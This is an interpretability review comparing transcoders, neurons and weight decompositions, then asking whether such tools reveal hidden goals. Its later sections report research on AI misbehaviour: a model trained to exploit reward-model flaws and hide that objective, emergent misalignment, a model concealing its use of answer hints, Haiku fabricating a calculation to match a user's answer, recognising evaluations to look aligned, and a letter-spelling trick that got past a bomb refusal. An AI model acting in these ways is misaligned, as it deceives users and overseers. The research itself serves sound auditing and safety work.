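Training begins with random encoder vectors. In two Top-k transcoders for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, neuron features ended training with encoder vectors unrelated to their starting ones. The other features had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their starting vectors. Two unrelated directions in this model typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so much of these features' encoder vectors is left over from the random start. Any connection weight calculated from such a vector would contain that noise. In the one JumpReLU transcoder with saved starting values, most active features had moved far from their starting vectors, whether or not they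 matched a neuron.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also tried starting each encoder at a neuron's direction plus a little noise. In a transcoder with 256,000 features, the share of encoders with a similarity above 0.5 to some neuron rose from 11% to 92%. The transcoder learned faster and reached about the same loss. Training can therefore produce very different encoders that give nearly the same output. The researchers suspect that training constrains encoders less than decoders, which fits what Korznikov and colleagues found in their small model with known neurons. This is a problem for tracing inputs, because the encoder determines which inputs a feature appears to have.

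Similar problems arise even without a transcoder. The researchers also trained an MLP of the same shape as layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B to imitate that layer. It left only 2.3% of the variation in the output unexplained, yet 27% of the original neurons had no close match in it. An imitation with a quarter as many neurons had close matches for only 6% of the originals.

### What transcoders do better

Transcoders still reproduce the layer's output more accurately than neurons do for the same number of active units. But Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the model's predictions stayed closer to the original's when they kept only the strongest neurons and applied one trained linear map than when they used transcoders. They infer that some of what transcoders capture makes no difference to the model's behaviour. The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because the researchers trained the map partly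 on those predictions and the published transcoders were not trained that way.

The clearest advantage of transcoders is in detecting two-word phrases, which bears directly on how models combine words. The researchers collected 1,500 pairs, such as "social security", whose words occur together much more often than chance. For each pair, they searched the first six layers for the one unit that best separated texts containing the phrase from texts containing only one of its words. They then checked whether the text that activated this unit most strongly contained the phrase.

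| Model | Transcoder features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 75.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 21.7% | 0.6% |

Neurons did much better at separating the phrases from the control texts. In the first layer of Gemma 3 4B, the best single neuron had an average AUC of 0.891, and eight neurons together reached 0.991, close to the transcoder's 0.996. Gurnee and colleagues had found the same pattern for "social security". The original layer does represent the phrases, but no single neuron is dedicated to them.

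The 75.6% figure comes from Gemma Scope, a set of transcoders released by Google DeepMind, and isn't typical. The Qwen transcoder in the table was specially trained to encourage features of varying generality. An ordinary Top-k transcoder for the same Qwen model separated the phrases about as well but passed the final check for only 2.6% of them. The near-zero result for neurons may also depend on the type of model. Gemma 4 26B is a mixture-of-experts model, which has many small MLPs and uses only a few of them on each token. Its neurons passed for 20.1% of the phrases, perhaps because it has many more neurons.

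A case study of the word "red" shows how a transcoder can isolate a concept that individual neurons mix with others. When Gemma 3 4B is asked to translate the Russian word for "red", it activates three neurons in layer 22. One responds to both "red" and "transparent", another to colour words in general, and the third to words that sound like "red", such as "ted" and "teddy". A Top-k transcoder had two features that responded most strongly only to "red" and did not closely match any of these neurons. Each feature was roughly a weighted sum of four neurons. For one feature, this sum had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the feature's decoder, compared with 0.73 for the best single neuron. But the Gemma Scope transcoder for the same layer had a feature that nearly copied the first neuron and also responded to both "red" and "transparent". The separation therefore depends on which transcoder is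 used, and the researchers call this single example preliminary.

### The gap in the early layers

Neuron features are least common in the early layers, where lexical features combine. Shabalin and Piotrowski built attribution graphs with nine transcoders and kept the ten most influential features at each token. Neuron features made up only 10% to 26% of these in the first third of the layers, where most features matched no neuron, and 38% to 77% in the last third. In two of the 13 transcoders, however, neuron features accounted for less of the activity in the later half of the layers than in the earlier half.

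If those features are as unreliable as the checks suggest, an attribution graph is least reliable at the point where "social" and "security" become one concept. But the researchers ran the repeat-training and starting-value tests on layer 22 of a 34-layer model, and the phrase test on the first six layers. The best phrase detectors were also in JumpReLU transcoders, in which many features recur without matching a neuron. Phrase features may well recur between runs, and training a second transcoder for an early layer would be enough to test this.

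If the model holds phrases in superposition, even correct phrase features would match no single neuron, so the absence of a matching neuron is weak evidence against a feature. A more useful test is whether the feature corresponds to a particular combination of neurons. The "red" features partly did, but nobody has established this for most features.

### Addition and line breaks

Two tasks that other researchers had already traced give a more direct test. In Llama 3.1 8B, addition depends heavily on 28 neurons in layer 18. Setting them to zero cuts accuracy from 94.3% to 23.6%. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for features in a transcoder with 131,000 features that write in the same directions as these neurons, and found 87. Of these, 63 had decoders that closely matched one of the neurons, and 24 did not. They then subtracted each group's contribution from the layer's output:

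| Features removed | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| None | 94.3% |
| The 63 that match a neuron | 75.2% |
| All 87 | 30.6% |

Removing only the 24 others had no noticeable effect, and the researchers regard them as products of incomplete training. But the table suggests that the 24 do contribute, because removing all 87 does far more harm than removing only the 63. Perhaps the two groups can stand in for each other, so removing the 24 has a noticeable effect only when the 63 are also gone. The features that match neurons matter for addition, but they don't account for the whole effect.

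The other task is deciding where to end a line in fixed-width text. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that are active at particular distances from the start of a line. To look for similar features in Gemma 3 4B, the researchers wrapped passages from *Pride and Prejudice* into lines of different lengths. Of the eight clearest features in layer 20, seven each followed a single neuron whose activity peaked at about the same position. A looser search across all layers found 142 features with a peak, but only 27 were neuron features. The match to single neurons therefore holds for the clearest features in one layer, and most of the candidates remain unexplained.

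In both cases, a few neurons already perform most of the computation. These cases show that a transcoder can recover such a mechanism, but they provide little evidence about concepts that a model spreads over many neurons.

### Describing rules instead of cases

Some researchers respond to these problems by changing what the dictionary contains. One such change is the sparse mixture of linear transforms from Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which uses small matrices, or transforms, in place of features:

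output = Σₜ φ(eₜ · x − bₜ) · UₜVₜx

The first factor is a single number that determines whether transform t is active and how strongly, like the encoder of a transcoder feature. The matrices Vₜ and Uₜ then map the whole vector x to an output, so one transform can produce different outputs for different inputs. Training penalises active transforms, as it does active features in a transcoder.

A single transform that is active whenever a text asks for a capital could turn "France" into "Paris" and "Japan" into "Tokyo", where a transcoder would need a feature for each country. How much this explains depends on whether the cases share a rule. If the directions for 50 countries and their capitals are unrelated, the matrix must have a rank of 50 and is a lookup table without separate entries that a researcher could label. The gain is clearer for something like addition, if the model places numbers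 in a regular geometric pattern.

In tests on the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, even the smallest mixtures reproduced the layer's output better than transcoders with the same number of active units trained with 1,024 times as much computation. In the Jacobian comparison, which used Anthropic's 18-layer model, transcoders had lower alignment than mixtures, and their alignment fell further as they grew, while the mixtures' alignment was more stable.

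These comparisons match the total number of parameters, but an active transform has a much higher rank than an active transcoder feature. With the mix of sizes used for Haiku, the average transform has a rank of about 83, while a transcoder feature has a rank of 1. The transforms' Jacobian can therefore contain many more directions for the same number of active units, which the researchers acknowledge is a likely reason for the better match. Counting the parameters used on each token would be a fairer measure of how simple the description is.

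The inputs that activate a transform are about as easy to identify as those that activate a transcoder feature. For example, one transform responds to full stops and another to text in Spanish. It is harder to tell what a transform does with its input. To find out, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the vectors before and after the layer and looked for the pairs of features that each transform connected most strongly. These lists were hard to interpret, probably because of interference weights. Attribution graphs worked better, but many connections ran through transforms for common words such as "is". In one case, a "France" feature activated a "Paris" feature through a transform that was also about France, which adds little to the explanation.

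### Taking the weights apart

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, avoid substitute layers altogether and divide up the model's own weights. Their method, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ꜀ u꜀v꜀ᵀ

Each subcomponent reads one direction, v꜀, and writes another, u꜀. The subcomponents and a small remainder add up exactly to the original matrix. Many sets of subcomponents could do this, so the method looks for one in which the model needs only a few subcomponents on any one token.

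A separate network predicts how necessary each subcomponent is at each token, with a score g꜀ from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary). During training, the method multiplies each subcomponent by a number m꜀ between g꜀ and 1 and requires the model's output to stay nearly the same. A subcomponent with a score of 1 therefore always keeps its full strength, while one with a score of 0 can be scaled down by any amount or removed. The method chooses some of these numbers at random and uses an adversarial search to find others that disrupt the output as much as possible. Further penalties keep the scores low and discourage subcomponents that are necessary on many different texts.

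The adversarial search catches errors that simple removal misses. Suppose one subcomponent raises the score of the next word by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that removes all the seemingly unneeded subcomponents at once would count both as unnecessary. The search removes only one of them, which changes the output, so the method has to count both as necessary.

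The same requirement discourages memorisation. A subcomponent that stored the answer to one text could be removed on all other texts, so the adversary could switch it on there and spoil the output. Consistent with this, the number of subcomponents in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when the researchers increased the number available eightfold, whereas the number of active transcoder features grew almost in proportion to the dictionary's size.

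Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition used about 10,000 subcomponents across the model's attention and MLP layers, and each token needed 205 of them on average. When they replaced all four MLPs, VPD increased the prediction loss less than transcoders with the same number of active units. But they had trained VPD to preserve the model's final output and the transcoders to reproduce each layer's output. When they trained the transcoders on the final output too, the best transcoders did better than VPD under the conditions those transcoders were trained for.

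Those transcoders, however, depended on the kind of input they were trained on. When several layers are replaced at once, a transcoder can receive either the original model's vectors or vectors that contain errors from earlier replacements. Transcoders trained on one kind of input and tested on the other raised the loss by roughly 1.6 to 3.5, while VPD raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 either way. The transcoders had apparently learned to compensate for each other's errors, which improves the output but doesn't show how the original layers work.

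VPD does worse on repeatability. When the researchers trained it again, its read and write directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 with their closest matches in the other run. Ordinary transcoders scored 0.81 on the same measure, and those trained on the final output scored 0.44. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally valid decompositions. If so, a transcoder feature's failure to recur is also weaker evidence against it, and the comparison with the original layer should count for more than the comparison between runs.

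### A short circuit and a complete one

Given "The princess lost", the 67-million-parameter model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues traced two main paths to this prediction. In the first path, an MLP subcomponent in the first layer responds to "princess", as it does to women's names and other words about women, and attention in the last layer carries this signal to "lost". The second path starts from the verb and raises the probability of a pronoun. The first path begins with a small step from a word to a meaning, though the subcomponent is also active in some scientific texts.

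Six subcomponents were enough to predict "her" with a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model's, so they would count as an excellent circuit on most measures. But when the adversary could partly restore the subcomponents left out, the probability fell below 0.0005. The researchers also selected a circuit with the adversary in place. It had 150 subcomponents, and its probability still fell to 0.443 in the worst case. The six subcomponents can produce the answer, but they leave out other computations that affect it, including ones that suppress competing answers. Bushnaq and colleagues expect the same problem wherever researchers judge a circuit by removing everything else in one fixed way, and the neuron circuits in Llama passed a test of this kind.

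The larger number isn't necessarily correct. An adversary can exploit random interference between parts of the network that play no real role on a given text, and a theoretical example by Bushnaq and colleagues shows that requiring complete robustness can rule out a decomposition that seems correct. They don't know how much robustness is enough. Their decomposition withstands about 20 steps of adversarial search, but after 160 steps the output bears little relation to the original.

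### An attribution graph is not the computation

On their account, even a complete graph of 150 subcomponents would not explain the computation. An attribution graph doesn't give the function that turns earlier values into a later one, and nobody could calculate the model's output from the graph without running the model. For example, the AND and OR features for "Michael" and "Jordan" had identical attributions. Looking up the bias distinguishes them, but that only completes the description of the transcoder, and the MLP may compute a different function.

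Bushnaq and colleagues apply this criticism to their own work. VPD divides the matrices on either side of an MLP's neurons into subcomponents, but it doesn't divide the activation function between them. New features arise at that function, where many subcomponents can contribute to the same neuron. A preliminary analysis suggests that the subcomponents interact there in simpler ways than they might have, but the researchers haven't yet worked out what functions these interactions compute.

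## Evidence from models with known goals

To test whether these methods could reveal a goal, researchers need a model whose goal they already know, just as they needed toy networks with known steps. Few such models exist, and researchers made most of them deliberately. In one, Anthropic traced the inputs to features connected with a goal the model had learned not to reveal.

### What tracing a goal would require

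A model with a goal may represent it with abstract features that its layers compute from earlier features. If so, tracing those earlier features could show which situations activate the goal and which concepts it involves. Each part of this argument depends on an assumption that could be false.

A goal may not be a feature at all. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), define an objective by behaviour alone. A model has one if it acts consistently with pursuing it in many settings, including settings that did not occur in training. Suppose training has rewarded a chatbot for adding chocolate to recipes and a closing rhyme to poems. It could have a shared feature for pleasing its graders, which is active in every chat:

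adds chocolate = ReLU(please graders + recipe − 1)

adds rhyme = ReLU(please graders + poem − 1)

Or it could have two separate habits:

adds chocolate = ReLU(chat + recipe − 1)

adds rhyme = ReLU(chat + poem − 1)

Both versions give the same answers in every chat about recipes or poems, but only the first has a feature for the goal. In a real model, the goal could also be spread across many features, each with a small effect and an unremarkable label.

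If a model has a feature that represents its goal, the transcoder has to learn that feature, which is less likely if the transcoder's training text rarely activates it. The traced inputs also have to be those the original layers use, but a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can skip steps in the original computation. Even correct inputs show only what activates the feature, so researchers also need to change the feature and see what the model does. To show a goal forming, they would have to repeat this analysis at several points during training.

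### A model trained to please its graders

A reward model imitates human ratings and scores a chatbot's answers during training. Marks and colleagues invented 52 flaws in such models, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate. They trained a language model on synthetic documents that presented these flaws as real, then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of them. The language model also exploited the other five, as well as new flaws described in a news article in its prompt. By the behavioural definition, it had acquired the objective of doing whatever reward models score highly. Marks and colleagues also trained it not to admit this objective when asked.

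Lindsey and colleagues trained a CLT with 10 million features on this model. The training text included the synthetic documents but no conversations with an assistant. In ordinary text, one feature responds almost only to a fictional Oxford study of reward models and the flaws it describes. The researchers gave the model 100 short questions and statements formatted as a conversation between a human and an assistant. The feature was active in all 100, whatever the subject. Without the formatting, it was active in only one, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris. One of the flaws described in the study concerns poems. Five more features, whose strongest examples were harder to interpret, were active in between 19% and 100% of the conversations and in at most 3% of the unformatted texts.

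The attribution graphs for two of the model's answers show how these features affect behaviour. In both, they receive their input mainly from features for the conversation format and for AI. They then combine with features for the subject, such as poetry or law, to activate features for adding something to a text that seems finished. After listing some top law schools, for example, the model reminded the user to call 911 on witnessing a crime. Lindsey and colleagues tested the later part of this path by suppressing the reward-model features:

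| Behaviour | Rewarded in training? | Normal rate | Rate after suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a rhyme about the poem it has just written | No | about 48% | about 12% |
| Mentioning 911 after the law schools | No | 42% | 6% |
| Urging the user to vote after the law schools | Yes, in political discussions | 56% | 0% |

The third graph covers a prompt asking for the best ingredient to put in a soup. The model answered "Chocolate", which training had directly rewarded. The reward-model features contributed only weakly, unlike in the other two graphs. Features that are active in recipes without chocolate but promote the word, such as one for herbs, contributed more. The model therefore seems to have both shared reward-model features and a separate learned tendency to suggest chocolate. Suppressing the reward-model features still changed the answer to "vegetables".

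The answers alone would not have shown this difference, because the chocolate and the rhyme look like the same kind of quirk. The answers also gave no sign that features for reward-model flaws were active during ordinary questions.

The case is weaker as a test of whether tracing can discover a goal, because the researchers already knew the goal and the CLT's training text contained documents describing it. The clearest evidence about the trigger came from comparing the feature's activity with and without the conversation format, which doesn't require a graph. The suppression experiments test what the features do, not where their activity comes from. Lindsey and colleagues think that fine-tuning most likely created the link from the conversation format, but they inferred this from the finished model without observing the link during training.

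They suggest that auditors could look for features tied to the conversation format in other models too, since these may reveal a model's most ingrained characteristics. This would not require guessing the goal. But they warn that their method could easily miss a computation that matters for safety, so finding nothing would be only modest evidence that a model is safe.

### Would an auditor have found the goal?

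In a more direct test, Marks and colleagues gave the model to four teams that did not know its objective or how it had been trained. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only send prompts and read the answers, did not.

The successful methods included searching the training data, using adversarial prompts to get the model to reveal information, and using sparse autoencoders to find features that were highly active on the synthetic documents. None of these methods traces the inputs to a feature. The fastest team used sparse autoencoders, but Marks and colleagues found that a simpler search for texts with similar meanings could have replaced them.

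The documents also made the game easier, because they explicitly stated the knowledge behind the objective. A goal that emerged from small influences across the whole training set would leave nothing so obvious to find. But the model was also deliberately trained to hide its objective, which may have made the game harder than a case where the goal arose naturally. When Anthropic later replicated the model, researchers again found a feature for reward-model flaws. They did not repeat the game and were unsure whether the feature would have helped an auditor.

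### A concept assembled by fine-tuning

Refusals in Claude 3.5 Haiku offer a less artificial example of a new abstract feature. Lindsey and colleagues found features that represent harmful requests and are active mainly in conversations. These features receive input from features for many particular kinds of harm, which are active mainly in ordinary text. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning built the general concept out of concepts from earlier training. Developers wanted the model to refuse such requests, so this isn't an emergent goal, but an unwanted goal could form in the same way.

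A failure of this mechanism made it possible to test one of its inputs. When a user asks directly how to make a bomb, features for "make" and "bomb" combine to activate features for making a bomb, which lead to the features for harmful requests. In the case that failed, the prompt asked the model to spell "bomb" from the first letters of other words and then say how to make one. The model wrote the word and began to comply. Features for bombs were active at that word, but the features for making a bomb were not.

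Lindsey and colleagues then activated a "make a bomb" feature there, at ten times the strength it had later in the answer. The features for harmful requests became active, and the model could refuse immediately. Activating more general "bomb" features never made a refusal the most likely response. This supports the idea that the later features depend on the combination rather than the word alone. But the steering was unnaturally strong, and it produced a refusal only when the researchers let the attention patterns change.

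Some of the relevant computation happens entirely in attention. In an early experiment, Anthropic gave Haiku 129 two-choice questions that it normally answered correctly. Accuracy fell to 48.1% when the prompt first stated that the user intended harm. A refusal feature and features that detect harm were together reducing the model's attention to the correct option. Suppressing the refusal feature alone restored accuracy to 93%. This reduction in attention explains why the model gets questions wrong that it could have answered correctly, but a graph that treats attention as fixed would not show it.

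### Traits that nobody trained directly

Emergent misalignment is closer to an unintended goal. Researchers fine-tune a model on one narrow kind of bad output, such as insecure code or wrong health advice, and the model begins to behave badly on unrelated subjects. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., 2026), a study from OpenAI, used sparse autoencoders to compare features before and after fine-tuning. It found several features that represent misaligned characters. One, for a toxic persona, controlled the misbehaviour most strongly, and its activity could predict whether a model would show emergent misalignment. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored normal behaviour.

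The change also weakened some features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes a feature for giving advice and explanations as a helpful assistant. Its activity fell more than any other feature's in misaligned models compared with control models. Strengthening it again brought the misalignment score below 1%, a larger improvement than any other feature gave.

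The features that change most during fine-tuning need not be the ones that cause the misbehaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, therefore looked for features that make a bad answer more likely, without comparing two models. For a feature with direction d, they estimated how much the error in predicting a given answer would rise if they replaced the feature's contribution with its average:

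attribution = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the model's vector at one token, ā is the average vector over many texts, and g is the gradient of the error with respect to a. If g · d is −0.2 and the vector lies 3 units above average in the feature's direction d, the attribution is 0.6. Replacing the feature with its average would then make this answer less likely. The estimate assumes the slope stays about the same between the feature's actual value and its average.

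For each prompt, the researchers averaged these attributions over its tokens, then subtracted the average for a good answer from the average for a bad one. They did this for 35 pairs of answers from a model fine-tuned on wrong health information, and for 148 pairs from another model that sometimes validated users' beliefs inappropriately. The same feature ranked first for both models. In ordinary text it responds to long, emotionally charged political arguments, and steering with it produced violent or extreme rhetoric. In models without these problems, the feature raised misaligned behaviour by 53% and inappropriate validation by 40%, more than any other feature they tested.

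This attribution links a feature to an answer, but finding goals in the way hoped would require tracing how earlier features produce the feature itself. None of the three OpenAI studies did that. They show that a persona feature can make a model misbehave, but not which inputs activate it on a harmless question, or how training on health advice strengthened it. Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning shows that a feature's activity changed, but not how it changed during training. The researchers knew what misbehaviour to look for, but they didn't choose the features in advance, so these were real discoveries. However, a persona is a way of behaving, which may not involve a goal.

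Researchers can also find similar changes in neurons, without a learned dictionary. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron in fine-tuned models with the same neuron in the original model. Some of the fine-tuned models had emergent misalignment, and others had backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when a trigger is present. They report that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had, and that the comparison helps an auditor find hidden behaviours.

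If this is generally true, an emergent goal may consist mostly of new connections between old concepts. The hidden-objective model fits this description, since it learned about reward-model flaws from documents and seems to have started activating that knowledge in every conversation only later. A list of its features might look much the same before and after the change, so it would be more informative to compare a feature's inputs at both times, which tracing could in principle do.

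### Looking for computation that fine-tuning added

Singhal and Kumar, in *Believe it or Not* (2026), used CLTs to compare a model before and after fine-tuning, though they compared errors instead of inputs. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B to use hints about the answers to multiple-choice questions without mentioning them in its written reasoning. The fine-tuned model answered 98% of the questions correctly with hints and 38% without.

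The researchers then applied CLTs trained on the original model to the fine-tuned one. They concluded that fine-tuning had added new computation where the CLTs no longer reconstructed the model's activity, mostly in layers 20 to 23. They also found two features, in layers 12 and 15, that were active on every prompt they tested in the fine-tuned model and on none in the original. They call these features candidate parts of a hiding circuit, but they had trained the behaviour themselves and did not trace what activates the features.

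Reconstruction error may grow because a layer is doing something new, or because it is doing the same thing to inputs that the CLT has not seen before. Fine-tuning had also changed the format of the answers, and the part of the error specific to hints was only about a tenth of the total change. Singhal and Kumar acknowledge that the CLTs therefore could not distinguish the use of hints from harmless changes in format.

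This also weakens their conclusion that the model conceals hints regardless of content. Their evidence is that the pattern of errors was nearly the same for correct and incorrect hints, with a correlation of 0.971. But if most of the change comes from the new format, the two patterns would be similar however the model handled the hints.

### Goals a few words ahead

Some models represent a word they are going to use before they write it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* sets two conditions for calling this planning. The representation must cause the model to produce the word later (forward planning), and it must also cause the model to write something beforehand that prepares for the word (backward planning). Predicting a later word from the model's activity isn't enough, because a model that always writes the same word would pass that test without planning.

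The simplest task requires planning only one word ahead. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write "an" because the next word is "accountant". The researchers tested five Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and used transcoders to trace their answers. The two smallest models always chose "a", which is more common, and only the largest got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. In the largest model's transcoder graphs, features for "accountant" activate features for saying "an".

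Removing the features for the planned word made correct "an" answers less likely. When the models had failed, multiplying these features by five often corrected the mistake, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The effects were much weaker when the researchers held all other features fixed. This suggests that the planned word acts partly through the intermediate features for "an", which is consistent with the graphs. But when the researchers steered with the planned-word features in other texts, the models often wrote the planned word but seldom the article, so the connection seems to depend on context.

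A test with rhyming couplets showed how limited this planning is. The models had to complete couplets from 985 first lines, and the largest model found a perfect rhyme about 60% of the time. In its graphs, features for the rhyme appear at the end of the first line. Near the end of the second line, other features make the model attend back to that position and retrieve the rhyme.

The researchers suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and activated the features for another sound. The larger models produced the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which is evidence of forward planning. But the words before the new rhyme did not lead into it any better than the original words did, so the study found little backward planning. A few features did make the models write a short phrase leading up to a planned word, such as "in the night". Haiku's rabbit couplet is a stronger example,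 since the model restructured a whole line to reach its planned word.

Haiku can also work backwards from a number. Lindsey and colleagues asked it to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and told it that the user had got 4. Haiku can't calculate this cosine directly. The graph shows features for 4 and for the coming multiplication by 5 combining to give 0.8, which the model then presented as the result of its calculation. Suppressing these features made 0.8 less likely, and changing the user's answer changed the supposed calculation to match. The graph shows an aim that can't be seen in the written reasoning, but only for one answer. It also doesn't explain why the model attends to the user's number. The researchers already had a clear idea of what they would find.

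The Qwen study also chose tasks with a known planned word. It compared models of different sizes, so it shows that planning is more common in larger models but not how planning develops during training. The researchers think models may learn to plan separately for each common task, since planning for "an" and planning a rhyme use different mechanisms. They also suggest that ordinary pretraining puts little pressure on models to plan, because the model always receives the correct next word even when it would have chosen another. Reinforcement learning may add more pressure, because the model has to continue from its own mistakes.

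A hidden goal may not produce a particular word for researchers to trace back from. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* proposes starting instead from a direction for a broader action, such as refusing or making a suggestion. Researchers would first have to find that direction by comparing cases where the model takes the action with cases where it doesn't. They could then trace the direction's inputs with the same attribution method, but few researchers have tried this.

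### Can early layers be left unexplained?

Tracing a goal back far enough would lead to the early layers that turn names and phrases into concepts. After the athlete study, Google DeepMind's researchers recommended treating this step as a black box. They expect most of the computation that matters for safety to happen in middle and late layers.

The hidden-objective case gives this view some support. Features for the conversation format, AI, poetry and law were enough to explain much of the model's behaviour, without an account of how it recognised a poem. If goals are made of concepts that researchers can already identify, explaining how early layers compute those concepts may add little.

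Others doubt that the early layers are so hard to understand. Shone and Dunlap cite their own companion study, which concluded that the way models implement facts is spread over many neurons but still interpretable. Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), arguing that most neurons are understandable in models with up to trillions of parameters. He also argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known tangled neurons, which were found in an early image model. He reports that at least 99% of the neurons in the last layer of image models are easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the architecture. He calls this a working hypothesis, and an image model's last layer is very different from a language model's early ones. But if he is right, the failure to explain the athlete lookup may be due more to the methods than to the layers.

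Some safety questions are also about lookup itself. A backdoor might respond to one name or phrase, in which case an auditor needs to know which words the early layers recognise. Another example is unlearning, training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap found that most methods they tested on cybersecurity knowledge seem to hide it instead of removing it, and that studying neurons helps to show how. Someone who studied only how later layers use a fact could miss that the fact is still in the model.

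Leaving early layers unexplained therefore seems reasonable when researchers want to know which concepts a goal uses, but less reasonable when they need to find its exact trigger or be sure that knowledge has been removed. They also need to locate the boundary correctly, because a CLT that skips steps can make a computation from the middle of the model appear to happen in its first layers, and researchers would then ignore it.

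### What laboratories use for safety work

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has applied this reasoning to its work as a whole. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes the team's move away from fully reverse-engineering models and towards methods that solve particular safety problems. One of its examples is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had fallen to 0%, partly because the model was better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction that represents recognising an evaluation, the rate rose to about 8%. They had to find this direction, but did not need to know which earlier features activate it.

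Anthropic has moved in a similar direction. Its *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that researchers have learned a great deal from sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs, but that the outputs of these methods are still complex and need interpretation. It introduces a method that turns a model's activity into text instead. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the company's team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the past year, the team's priorities have shifted towards research that could improve safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring misalignment that a model doesn't express in words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

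Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, according to its system card. OpenAI reports that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The weak planning in Qwen models with at most 14 billion parameters is therefore little reassurance about today's strongest models.

These findings make internal evidence more valuable, but they don't favour input tracing over other internal methods. A monitor may only need to detect that a feature is active, while explaining why a model misbehaved requires working back to causes. In their survey, Barez and colleagues consider it unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable or sufficient for the most serious failures that behavioural tests miss, such as deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims.
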